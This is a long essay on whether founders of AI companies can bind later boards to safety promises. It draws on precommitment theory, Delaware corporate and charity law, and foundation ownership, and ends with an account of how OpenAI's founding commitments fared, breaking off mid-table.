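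The nobleman promised away property that a later person would own, since he had not yet inherited it. Founders who give some of their own votes to a trust before selling any shares are giving away something they already own, and later investors buy what is left. This answers part of Beck's objection, but only for people who come to the firm by choice.

### Holmes and Waldron

Constitutions are a harder case because nobody chooses which country to be born in. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) starts with Jean-Jacques Rousseau's complaint that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future, and asks why a framework that Americans ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people alive now.

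His answer was that constitutional limits also make self-government possible. The philosopher János Kis explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* that a crowd of individuals cannot decide anything together until it has a way of deciding. If people could reopen the voting rules every time they lost a vote, they would never get to the question itself. By making those rules hard to change, the founders enable later generations to act as a group. A company's charter does the same when it specifies who elects the board and how many votes each share carries.

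Jeremy Waldron accepted that groups need procedures but denied that adopting them is self-binding, because majority rule does not rule out any particular decision. Ulysses, by contrast, wanted to prevent one specific act, swimming to the Sirens, and a bill of rights enforced by judges is also meant to block certain laws. Holmes's argument therefore supports procedures better than it supports limits on what can be decided. In a company, it supports the rule that stockholders elect directors much better than it supports a permanent ban on selling to the military.

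Waldron's main objection was that citizens are not in Ulysses' position. Ulysses was lucid when he gave his orders and knew that he would later be enchanted. Citizens disagree in good faith about free speech or abortion, and they also disagreed when the constitution was new. If a later majority wants to change a right, the balance of opinion has moved, and it is unfair to treat the earlier majority as sane and the later one as bewitched. Waldron saw "self-assurance combined with mistrust" in entrenchment, since the founders trust their own judgement and assume that anyone who disagrees later will be wrong. He thought that a delay would deal with sudden panics.

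His second objection resembles his point about the car keys. Ulysses gave his crew exact instructions that left them nothing to decide, but judges have to work out what abstract words such as "equality" require. The people have therefore handed the decision to judges more than they have bound themselves.

Estlund (2000) points out that, in Waldron's view, legitimate authority needs to accommodate only reasonable, good-faith disagreement. Waldron's objection therefore protects new directors who honestly believe that an old safety rule does more harm than good, but not those who still think the rule is right and drop it for the money. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart.

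### Elster changes his mind

Elster came to agree with much of this. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* he had suggested that regular elections could be a way for voters to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness. In *Ulysses Unbound* he called that a mistake because, in a line Rothwell quotes, "no electorate ever did anything of the kind." He had treated a useful effect of elections as the reason they exist.

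Elster was influenced by a remark from his friend Jens Arup Seip, a Norwegian historian, who said, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this was too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. He added that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

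Seip's remark is a useful test of any founder's pledge. Suppose founders require all later boards to follow a mission but keep enough votes to change the requirement themselves. They have bound their successors and minority investors, but hardly themselves. The arrangement is not necessarily bad, since those people may need binding, but the founders have to justify it as a use of power over others, not by appealing to everyone's right to limit his own freedom.

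### Honest people under pressure

Kis's defence of precommitment is the most useful one for companies because it does not assume that anyone will become irrational. He accepts Waldron's assumption that citizens and politicians care about justice, and he accepts that they will keep disagreeing about which decisions are right. But he thinks they can agree that some procedures are more likely than others to produce right decisions, because they can look at what the decision-makers know and what pressures they face.

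Kis illustrates this with a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each voter's accuracy to 45 percent, the majority is right only about 16 percent of the time, and adding voters makes it less reliable. Kis argues that ordinary voters have little reason to study complicated questions, since one vote almost never decides the result, so they may all err in the same direction. Elected representatives have more time and more reason to study them.

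Representatives need to be re-elected. If a party opposes a popular proposal because it knows the proposal would violate a minority's rights, it could lose the election to a party that would do more harm. An honest politician may therefore decide to give way. Judges do not face that choice, and a single person can bring a case to them without first winning over a majority. Kis concludes that a legislature of decent people still has reason to submit some of its decisions to judges.

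An AI laboratory that considers itself the most careful in the field can reason just as the party does. It may think that keeping a safety promise would let a less careful rival get ahead, and that breaking it is therefore safer. Its directors may be sincere and occasionally right. But if they all own shares, their judgements will tend to lean the same way, and adding more directors who own shares would not fix that. This is one more reason to leave the decision to an outside enforcer without shares.

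Kis does not defend permanent rules, however. He answers Waldron's second objection by saying that people can control a decision-maker afterwards instead of giving exact orders beforehand. Voters can remove their representatives, and a broad and lasting majority can amend the constitution to overrule the judges. He thinks such amendments should be hard but must be possible. His argument therefore supports supermajority requirements much better than eternity clauses. It also relies on elected officials appointing the judges. A trust whose members choose their own successors has no such link to the people it is supposed to serve.

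Another defence helps less. Rothwell argues that both sides wrongly assume people must choose a commitment for it to be real, when they often have no control over whether they are committed. This may explain how a new director can have obligations she did not create, but it does not show that any particular obligation is a good one.

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argues that a constitution's authority comes from how it was adopted. In his view, as *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) describes it, citizens occasionally argue about fundamentals at length and reach wide agreement, and the result deserves more authority than the ordinary votes of a distracted legislature. Waldron objected that a good procedure cannot make its result democratic, since a people could vote for a dictatorship. González-Ricoy thinks the objection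 holds for political rights, such as the right to vote, but not for others. Privacy rights, for instance, are neither democratic nor undemocratic in themselves, so their democratic status depends on how people adopted them. Few companies could use either version of this defence, because a handful of founders and their lawyers normally write the charter in private.

### Founders, investors and the public

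Consent is easier to find in a company than in a country. Someone offered a board seat can read the charter first and decline. An investor who buys shares knowing that a trust can appoint directors has agreed to that risk, and has probably paid less because of it. If he later complains that the trust is costing him money, he is asking for something he did not buy. He can also sell his shares, which is much easier than leaving a country.

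This consent varies widely in quality. The first investors negotiate terms with lawyers, while someone who owns shares through a pension fund may not know the trust exists. Employees who joined because of the founders' promise have a different complaint, since they lose out if the firm is *not* bound. Consent to a rule includes consent to the procedure for changing it. If the charter openly allows a large majority of stockholders to remove the trust, people who relied on the trust cannot claim they had no warning.

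The public never agreed to the founders' promise. People who will never own a share may lose their jobs to the firm's models or be harmed in an accident, and nobody asked them whether the promise was strong enough or whether later directors could drop it. They have a stronger claim to protection than the investors do, but a claim to safety does not by itself show that the founders picked the right promise or the right trustees.

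Waldron's complaint also applies less strongly to a company's charter. He thought a constitution takes something from citizens because it can stop elected legislators from making a law. Under a charter, a legislature can still regulate the firm if the trustees behave badly or the founders' promise turns out to be foolish. The people who lose freedom under the charter are mostly directors and stockholders, who have no democratic right to run an AI company as they please.

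Founders have some right to bind their successors, at least if they do it openly and before they sell the shares. That right is weakest when the successors have learned something the founders could not have known.

### Learning or temptation?

In Schelling's example, a smoker arranges to pay a large forfeit if anyone catches him smoking. Later, researchers discover that some people can smoke without harm and that he is one of them. Holding him to his vow would now be pointless. But he would be glad to believe such a discovery, and an arrangement that releases him whenever he has a plausible excuse will not keep him off cigarettes for long.

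It helps to ask who gains from changing the earlier decision, whether the evidence is new, and whether the people who made it foresaw the situation. Suppose a firm has promised not to release any model until outside experts have tested it for dangerous abilities, and now wants to drop the promise. The table compares four reasons the firm might give.

| The firm's reason | Who gains | New evidence about the danger? | Foreseen? |
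|---|---|---|---|
| Research has shown that models of this kind cannot have the abilities in question | The firm and its customers | Yes | No |
| Testing delays sales, and investors are impatient | The firm and its investors | No | Yes |
| A rival has released a similar model without tests | The firm | Perhaps, if the rival's model has been in use for a while | Yes |
| The only qualified testers have gone out of business | The firm | No | Probably not |

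The first reason looks like learning and the second like temptation. The founders presumably wanted a binding promise to guard against investors' impatience, so that impatience is no reason to end the promise. The fourth reason is bad luck rather than learning or temptation. The firm cannot keep the promise exactly as written, but it can look for other testers, and if it drops testing altogether, it is using bad luck as an excuse.

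The third is the difficult one. Competition is the most predictable pressure in the industry, and the firm would gain from giving in to it. Yet if the rival's model is just as dangerous and already available, holding back a second one may protect hardly anybody. The rival's release matters if the promise was meant to reduce the total danger, but a promise meant to show that one firm would behave well whatever others did is most important in exactly this situation.

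None of these questions settles a case alone. The firm gains in every row, so a gain should make outsiders look harder without making them assume bad faith. The people who enforce the promise may have interests too, since trustees could enjoy their power or fear blame for an accident more than they value a useful product. New evidence can also concern the burden of keeping a promise as well as the danger. Ahab learned something about pain when the iron touched him. A firm might likewise discover that its promise costs ten times what anyone expected. That is worth knowing, but a firm that wants to be released will always be inclined to think the cost is too high.

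Somebody will make mistakes either way. Let C be the cost of holding the firm to a promise that no longer does any good, D the damage from releasing it too early, and P the probability that its reason is sound. Releasing it is the better choice only if P × C is greater than (1 − P) × D, which means

P > D/(C + D).

If C is $1 billion in lost sales and D is $9 billion in harm, the firm should be released only if its reason is more than 90 percent likely to be sound. But stockholders bear the lost sales, while most of the harm falls on strangers. A board that counts only a tenth of the harm will set the bar at about 47 percent, and could therefore release the firm far too easily even if it weighs the evidence honestly.

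The firm can make the judgement easier by recording, when it makes the promise, which pressures it expects and what evidence would change its mind. A later board can still disagree with that record, but it will have to explain why a pressure the founders predicted should count as new information.

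## What can company and charity law make irrevocable?

Founders who want to bind later boards, and not only leave them a record, can put their promise in the company's charter, give an outsider a veto over changing it, or hand control of the company to a charity. Very little of this is strictly irrevocable. The law mostly lets founders choose whose consent a later board will need to break the promise, and some people's consent is much harder to get than others'.

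### Changing a charter

A Delaware charter is not a "forever" contract, according to Open Casebook, but directors and stockholders can normally change it only by acting together. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board first adopts a resolution proposing the change, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it.

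Unvoted shares therefore count against the change. If holders of 60 percent of the shares vote, more than five-sixths of those votes have to be in favour. Stockholders also cannot start the process. If a board persuades them to drop a promise and they later regret it, they have to persuade the directors to restore it or replace the directors.

Founders can make a charter provision harder to amend by adding a supermajority requirement, which only the same supermajority can then repeal. Fidesz deleted Hungary's four-fifths rule with a two-thirds vote, but a Delaware company could not remove a supermajority requirement with a smaller majority. If the requirement is 80 percent of the outstanding shares and only 75 percent ever vote, the provision it protects is in practice unamendable. But anyone with more than 20 percent of the votes also gets a veto, and may use it for purposes the founders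 never intended.

A company can also issue shares with special powers. If an amendment would weaken the powers, preferences or special rights of one class of shares, the holders of that class must approve it in a separate vote. A class can consist of a single share, which gives its holder a veto over any amendment that would weaken that share's powers or rights.

This veto protects the rights attached to the share, but not the company's purpose. In a Delaware case decided in 2024, holders of nonvoting shares in Fox and Snap wanted a class vote on amendments that shielded officers from some lawsuits. They lost because the ability to sue was not a special right of their class. Similarly, a trust with a special share could keep its power to elect directors but be unable to stop the other stockholders from deleting a safety clause, unless the charter expressly gave the trust a vote on that clause.

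### Leaving public benefit status

A company's status as a public benefit corporation is also just a charter provision. Giving it up took a two-thirds vote until 2020, when Delaware reduced the threshold to a majority of the outstanding shares (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Founders who want the old threshold can write it into the charter.

Listing a company's shares can make it easier for stockholders to sue. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the ordinary threshold of 2 percent of the shares is worth $30 billion, which almost no outsider could have met. Now that the company is public, stockholders need only $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,000 at the offering price. Winning is much harder, because under the Delaware Code directors satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgement would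 approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict.

A specific prohibition may be easier to enforce than a duty to balance. The Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter allows a stockholder to ask a court to stop a company from doing something its charter gives it no power to do. The state's attorney general can also sue to stop unauthorised business or to dissolve the company. The 2 percent threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty, so if a charter barred the company from releasing a model before outside testers had reported, a stockholder with a single share could plausibly sue. Founders rarely write such limits, because most want a charter that permits any lawful business.

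### What directors cannot sign away

Delaware's courts have let boards bind their successors without stockholder approval, but only within limits set mainly in takeover cases.

In August 1998 the software company Mentor Graphics made a hostile bid for Quickturn, whose systems tested chip designs, and began a campaign to replace Quickturn's board. Quickturn had a poison pill, a plan that makes a takeover ruinously expensive by letting other stockholders buy cheap new shares if a bidder acquires too much of the company. A board can remove a pill, but Quickturn's directors added a rule that barred a newly elected board from doing so for six months if removal would help whoever had backed its election.

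In *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down the six-month rule. State law gives every elected board full power to manage the company, and only the charter or another statute can limit that power, so directors cannot tell their successors what to do. They may be able to delay their own replacement, since the lower court upheld the Quickturn directors' decision to postpone the stockholders' meeting by about three months.

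Directors cannot bind themselves completely either. In 2002 NCS Healthcare, a struggling pharmacy company, agreed to merge with Genesis for shares worth about $1.60 per NCS share. A rival, Omnicare, had already proposed $3, but with conditions. Genesis expected Omnicare to bid again and insisted on certainty that the merger would go through. NCS promised to hold the stockholder vote whatever happened, and its two founders, who controlled most of the votes, promised to vote yes. The agreement had no fiduciary out, a clause that lets directors withdraw if their duties require it.

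Omnicare then made a firm offer of $3.50 a share. The NCS board withdrew its support for Genesis, but the founders' votes had already decided the result. The Delaware Supreme Court voted three to two against enforcing the arrangement, with Justice Holland writing for the majority (*Omnicare, Inc. v. NCS Healthcare, Inc.*, 2003). Omnicare eventually paid $5.50 a share.

The dissenters thought the majority was judging with hindsight, since without the lock there might have been no Genesis deal and Omnicare might never have improved its offer. One of them, Justice Steele, objected that the court was discouraging "precommitment strategies" that two careful parties had negotiated. Laster (2012) replied in *Omnicare's Silver Lining* that the ruling is itself a precommitment, because directors who cannot lawfully agree to a complete lock have more leverage against a buyer who demands one. Schelling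 made the same point about diplomats whose legislature has limited what they can concede.

Lawyers soon found a way around *Omnicare*. If the main stockholders sign written consents within hours of the merger agreement, the vote is over before a rival can bid. More importantly, neither case stops a company from making ordinary long-term contracts. A board can rent computers for ten years, and its successors have to pay. Contracts are a problem when they take over the board's job of deciding what the company should do. A promise never to release a certain kind of model could count as either kind of contract. If its drafters add a fiduciary out to be safe, the promise again depends on the directors' judgement.

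### The Moelis agreement

In 2014, just before going public, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. It required his consent for 18 categories of action, including issuing preferred stock and borrowing more than $20 million, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*. A pension fund that owned shares challenged the agreement nine years later. In February 2024 the judge, Laster, ruled that much of it was void because it took decisions away from the board without the charter's authority.

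Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature changed the law within months. A company can now contract with current or prospective stockholders to restrict its own actions, or to get someone's consent before acting. The board sets the minimum the stockholder must give in return. A court will not enforce a term that conflicts with the charter, or that would be illegal even in a charter.

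The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision on January 20, 2026, without deciding whether he was right about the agreement. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter. The terms were therefore at worst voidable, meaning they stood unless someone challenged them in time, and the fund had waited too long. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026), Cooley expects the ruling to make similar challenges harder.

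An AI firm could use the new law to give an outside safety body a binding veto without a stockholder vote. The law covers only contracts with stockholders, so the body would need to own at least one share. But the company and the body could also cancel the contract without asking the other stockholders, so an investor would be a poor choice to hold the veto.

### Ways out of a protected clause

Delaware's courts have let companies escape protected clauses by moving or merging. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required a two-thirds vote to change certain articles. In 2024 the company's board proposed to turn it into a Nevada corporation with a new charter. The chief executive controlled about 49 percent of the votes, so he needed very little additional support for a majority but nearly 18 more percentage points for two-thirds.

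In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.*, a stockholder argued that moving a company's incorporation out of Delaware changes the protected articles of its charter, because the move replaces the whole charter. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti (2024) rejected this argument. Delaware law treats moving and amending the charter as separate routes, so a company that follows the rules for moving does not also have to follow the rules for amending. Until 2022, such a move needed the consent of every stockholder. It now needs a majority unless the charter says otherwise.

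A merger can also bypass a supermajority clause that protects part of a charter. In 1999 the delivery company UPS merged into a subsidiary of a new parent company with a different charter, and its stockholders received shares in the parent. A supermajority clause covering "any amendments to or deletion of" a protected article did not apply. A year earlier, the Delaware Supreme Court had told drafters they could avoid this by covering changes made "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In a 1992 case, the words "or otherwise" alone had not been enough. For companies formed before August 2022, a restriction on mergers automatically covers a move out of state too, but newer companies have to mention such moves in the restriction.

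A company can also sell its business. The buyer gets the models, the computers and most of the staff, but not the charter. Selling substantially all the assets takes a majority vote of the stockholders, but the board can usually sell a smaller part without their vote, even if that part is the laboratory the promise was about. Dissolving the company also takes a majority vote. Once the company has paid its debts, the stockholders divide what is left and can invest it in a new company that never made the promise.

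Issuing new shares is a less conspicuous way to remove a veto. Suppose stockholders who support a safety clause hold 35 percent of the votes, enough to block a two-thirds majority. If the company sells other people new voting shares equal to 10 percent of the existing ones, the supporters' stake falls to 31.8 percent and they lose their veto. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, stockholders have no right to buy their portion of a new issue unless the charter grants one. The board can issue shares up to the charter's maximum without a stockholder vote, although stock exchanges often require one for large issues.

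Nearly all these exits begin with a board decision. A body with the power to elect most of the directors, such as Anthropic's trust, can therefore guard against exits that the charter's drafters overlooked, but only for as long as it keeps that power.

### Property given to charity

In a company, the people who can vote to break a promise often gain from doing so. Charity law deals with this by leaving nobody entitled to the gain. A charity has no stockholders, and its directors must use its property for its stated purpose. They cannot distribute that property to themselves, even if they all agree.

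Members of the public usually cannot sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, so the state attorney general does so on their behalf. This authority gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California their leverage in their agreements with OpenAI. If a charity's purpose becomes impossible or illegal, or in many states wasteful, a court can choose a new one close to the original under the doctrine of *cy-près* ("as near as possible"). This lets a charity escape its original purpose, but it must first persuade a judge.

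A charity's charter can be easy to change. In Delaware, a majority of a nonprofit's governing body can amend it without a vote of members, unless the charter requires one. But a charity that rewrites its purpose may still have to use the property it already holds for the old one. Queen of Angels Hospital, a nonprofit in Los Angeles, leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. In 1977 a California court held that the nonprofit had to keep running a hospital, even though the clinics were also charitable, because running one was its main purpose under its charter.

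Charity law is better at protecting the value of a charity's property than at keeping a business under a charity's control. A Delaware nonprofit cannot merge with a public benefit corporation, but it can generally sell its business for a fair price and spend the proceeds on its purpose. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in the 1990s, the state required it to endow two foundations with more than $3 billion. A charity that sold an AI laboratory at full price might do a lot of good with the proceeds while having no say over what the laboratory did next.

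The attorney general may also have other aims. A charitable trust that supports a school for poor children controls the Hershey chocolate company. In 2002 its trustees decided to sell their stake, which would have given the school a safer mix of investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them because the town might lose jobs, and they dropped the sale. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost Hershey's stockholders about $2.7 billion, of which the trust bore roughly $850 million. The attorney general kept Hershey under the trust's control, but it is doubtful that this helped the children.

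### Golden shares, purpose trusts and foundations

Founders who still want outside investors can separate control of a company from its profits. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas 2022) begins with Etsy, an online marketplace that did not separate them. Etsy promised to build "a more fulfilling and lasting world" through handmade goods, took venture capital, and sold shares to the public in 2015. Two years later, after investors complained about slow growth, its board fired the chief executive, and the new management disbanded the team responsible for the mission. The investors did well, with the share price up more than 2,100 percent by September 2021.

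In the model Thomas examines, managers hold all the ordinary votes but have no right to profits. Investors cannot vote but have a right to profits, usually up to a cap. An independent foundation holds a single golden share, which lets it veto a sale, a liquidation, an exit from public benefit status, or a change to the stated benefit. The foundation's charter requires it to veto any such proposal without considering the merits, as Thomas explains in *Private Ordering in Social Enterprise* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

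The foundation cannot be persuaded to change its position, even if a sale becomes the only way to save the company. When Thomas wrote, the Purpose Foundation in Switzerland was the only organisation doing this job. If it closed or lost interest, the companies that relied on it would have to find another guardian.

A purpose trust has trustees who serve a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Ordinary trusts depend on beneficiaries to sue trustees who misbehave, so a purpose trust needs someone else to do this, often an enforcer named in its founding deed. Lu's *Set It in Stone* describes how the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia irrevocably transferred all the voting stock, 2 percent of the shares, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust in 2022. The other 98 percent went to a nonprofit that spends the company's profits on fighting climate change.

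Lu considers Patagonia's trust stronger than public benefit status because stockholders who might prefer higher profits can no longer amend the mission away. But family members and their close advisers oversee the trust, so it depends heavily on the successors they choose. Patagonia was also an established, profitable company that did not need to raise billions of dollars from outside investors.

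In foundation ownership, one foundation usually has both a controlling vote and a share of the profits. This is common in Denmark. For example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about 77 percent of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk through a holding company that owns about 28 percent of the shares. A founder who gives shares to a Danish foundation cannot take them back, and the board needs official permission to change the foundation's purpose.

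American tax law makes it harder for a private foundation to control a company, because the foundation and its insiders can usually hold no more than 20 percent of the voting stock between them. Since 2018, foundations that own all the voting stock and give all the profits to charity have been exempt, but a firm that wants outside stockholders cannot use this exception. Other kinds of nonprofit do not face the same limit.

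### Do foundation-owned companies last?

Steen Thomsen and his colleagues at Copenhagen Business School have produced much of the evidence on foundation-owned companies. In a 2018 study of Danish companies, they found that foundation-owned firms survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other firms. Advocates often quote an estimate from this research that about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of others.

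Some of this gap is probably selection. Founders tend to give foundations companies that are already large and profitable, and those would have outlived the average firm anyway. Survival is also a poor measure of whether a company kept its promises. A company that never sells itself and borrows little can last a long time whether or not it pursues its mission, just as a constitution can survive after a president has abolished its term limits.

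The financial results are harder to dismiss. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than other listed companies after adjusting for risk, although one would expect a company to become wasteful when nobody in control has a personal stake in its profits. Foundation ownership does not seem to ruin a business, at least in Denmark, where the state supervises these foundations. Nobody has tested this form of ownership on a company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars in a race against rivals.

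### Managers who answer to nobody

The main criticism of all three arrangements is that they protect managers along with the mission. Thomas notes that a golden share blocks the sale of a company but doesn't control its daily decisions, which determine whether it does any good. Managers who hold all the votes can raise their own salaries, pursue pet projects and stay on after they are no longer effective. The low turnover of managers in Denmark could reflect either patience or an unwillingness to fire them.

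A foundation can hold the managers of a company it owns to account. Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies and found that they did better when the foundation kept its distance from the managers, for example by not sharing directors with the company. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen steeply, its chairman and six other directors agreed to leave following a dispute with the company's foundation over how quickly to renew the board. The foundation's own chairman, a former chief executive of the company, took over as chairman. However, the foundation intervened over commercial performance, and by putting its own chairman in charge it gave up some of the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen had linked to better results.

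Thomas suggests writing measurable social goals into the charter. If the company missed them, investors could temporarily gain votes or make it buy back their shares at a set price. Giving investors votes seems a poor penalty for neglecting safety, because many of them would use the votes to neglect it further. The buyback is better because, like a bond, it costs the company money without changing who controls it. Both penalties require someone to measure honestly whether the company met its goals, which is harder for safety than for sales.

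Defenders can also reply that ordinary stockholders do little to protect a company's mission. Etsy's investors held its managers to account very effectively, but for growth. An AI firm's founders therefore have to choose between guardians who may be lax in enforcing the mission and investors who will push for growth instead.

### Who can undo each provision?

A slow procedure gives employees, regulators and journalists time to object. The Trade Desk's board approved the move to Nevada on September 20, 2024, and scheduled the vote for November 14, which gave opponents 55 days. The times in the table are rough, and a lawsuit can lengthen any of them.

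| Provision | Who can undo it | By what vote | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy adopted by the board | The directors | A majority of the directors | One meeting |
| Contract with a stockholder | The company and that stockholder | Usually only the board's approval | One day |
| Limit that directors place on their successors without authority in the charter | A court, if someone sues | None | About four months in *Quickturn* |
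| Ordinary charter clause, including public benefit status | The board and the stockholders | A majority of the outstanding voting stock | About two months in a listed company, or a day in a private one if the main holders agree |
| Charter clause with a supermajority requirement | The board and the stockholders | The stated supermajority, or a majority if the clause fails to cover mergers and moves | The same |
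| Golden share | Its holder, with the board and the stockholders | The holder's consent and the usual vote | The same if the holder consents, and never if its own rules forbid it and stay in force |
| Purpose trust | Whoever the trust deed names, or a court | Whatever the deed requires | Days to years, depending on the deed |
| Danish foundation's purpose | The foundation's board and the authorities | A board decision and official permission | Probably months |
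| Property dedicated to charity | A court, usually after hearing from the attorney general | None | Months or years |

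## What became of OpenAI's founding commitments?

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity, one of the strongest commitment devices available. Over the next four years, the organisation published a promise about racing and limited investors' profits. By December 2026, the charity still controlled the business, but the limit on profits was gone and the promise about racing had never visibly taken effect.

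### The nonprofit

The founders set OpenAI up in Delaware in December 2015. Under its certificate of incorporation, it did not exist for anyone's private gain and would seek to open source its technology "when applicable". The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce the first commitment under charity law. But the directors could create subsidiaries and decide what to publish without asking either official.

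OpenAI worked free from the need for a financial return, as its founders had wanted, for less than four years. Its backers had pledged $1 billion, but it later disclosed that it had received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and began taking investors' money. It gave up most of its openness soon afterwards, and has kept the weights of its leading models private since 2020.

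### The Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

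Only OpenAI's reputation backed this promise, which would apply just when the company was most tempted to break it. OpenAI's leaders could also rewrite the Charter whenever they liked.

The trigger is also vague. OpenAI has to judge whether a rival shares its values and is careful, and how likely it is to succeed. If OpenAI's researchers put a careful rival's chance of success at 55 percent, managers who wanted to keep competing would only have to argue the figure down to 50 or claim that OpenAI would get there first. No outsider could show that they were wrong. Competition authorities might also object if two leading firms agreed to stop competing.

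OpenAI has not publicly named a rival that meets the test, and it was still competing in December 2026. Nobody can say with confidence whether it has kept the promise.

The Charter did gain some outside backing in 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's business to publish it. Under the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the business will also use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. But California's list of changes that require advance notice does not include changes to the Charter.

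### The profit cap

OpenAI announced the cap on investors' returns in March 2019, along with its new subsidiary. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose investors put in $1 billion in total, so they can take out up to $100 billion, and the nonprofit receives nothing until they reach that limit. The table compares this with an uncapped 26 percent stake, the share the nonprofit received in 2025.

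| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's share with a 100-fold cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the equity |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit does better with the cap only if the total exceeds about $135 billion, which is $100 billion divided by 0.74. OpenAI's real caps were more complicated. If later investors had put in another $10 billion with a tenfold limit, for example, the owners could have taken $200 billion before the nonprofit received anything, and the threshold would have been about $270 billion. A 100-fold cap therefore left the nonprofit with little unless OpenAI was extraordinarily successful. The founders were planning for that kind of success, and in the bottom row the nonprofit receives $640 billion more with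 the cap than without it.

The cap was a term in OpenAI's agreements with its investors, who would gain from its removal and so had no reason to enforce it. That left the nonprofit's directors as its main protection. The cap was already weakening by 2023, when press reports described a change that would let it rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would grow to roughly 620-fold in ten years.

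Investors then made their funding conditional on removing the cap on their returns. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had agreed to invest $40 billion, but half of it depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, whose value is not capped.

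### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's leaders had wanted to go further. In December 2024 they announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have received shares in the company and used them to fund charitable work.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, after news of OpenAI's proposed restructuring came out. She was acting for the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, union leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

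On May 5, 2025, OpenAI withdrew the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it did not concede the argument. Ten days later, it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

In a press release, the Delaware Department of Justice credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. This comes from the attorneys general's own side, but OpenAI's account is similar. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its board chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the company had made several changes as a result of the discussions and was better for them.

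### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, a reorganisation of its ownership, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the equity, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

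New share issues appear to have since diluted the Foundation's stake to about 22.5 percent. The dilution has not weakened the Foundation's control, which comes from a separate class of stock, Class N. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, it can appoint and remove every director of the company.

Under the agreements with the two states, the company has the same mission as the Foundation. On safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, which is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. The Foundation must approve in writing any change to the mission, any sale of the company and most new voting shares. It must also approve changes that specifically harm its Class N rights, including changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", which closes the gap that UPS used.

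The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but cannot be a director.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the chief executive, or someone he designates, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee would have to step in to overrule him. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly tell how well such a company governs itself, because it has to publish so little.

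The terms are not equally hard to change.

| Term | Who on OpenAI's side must agree to a change | California attorney general's position |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's control of the company's board | The Foundation's directors | 21 days' notice |
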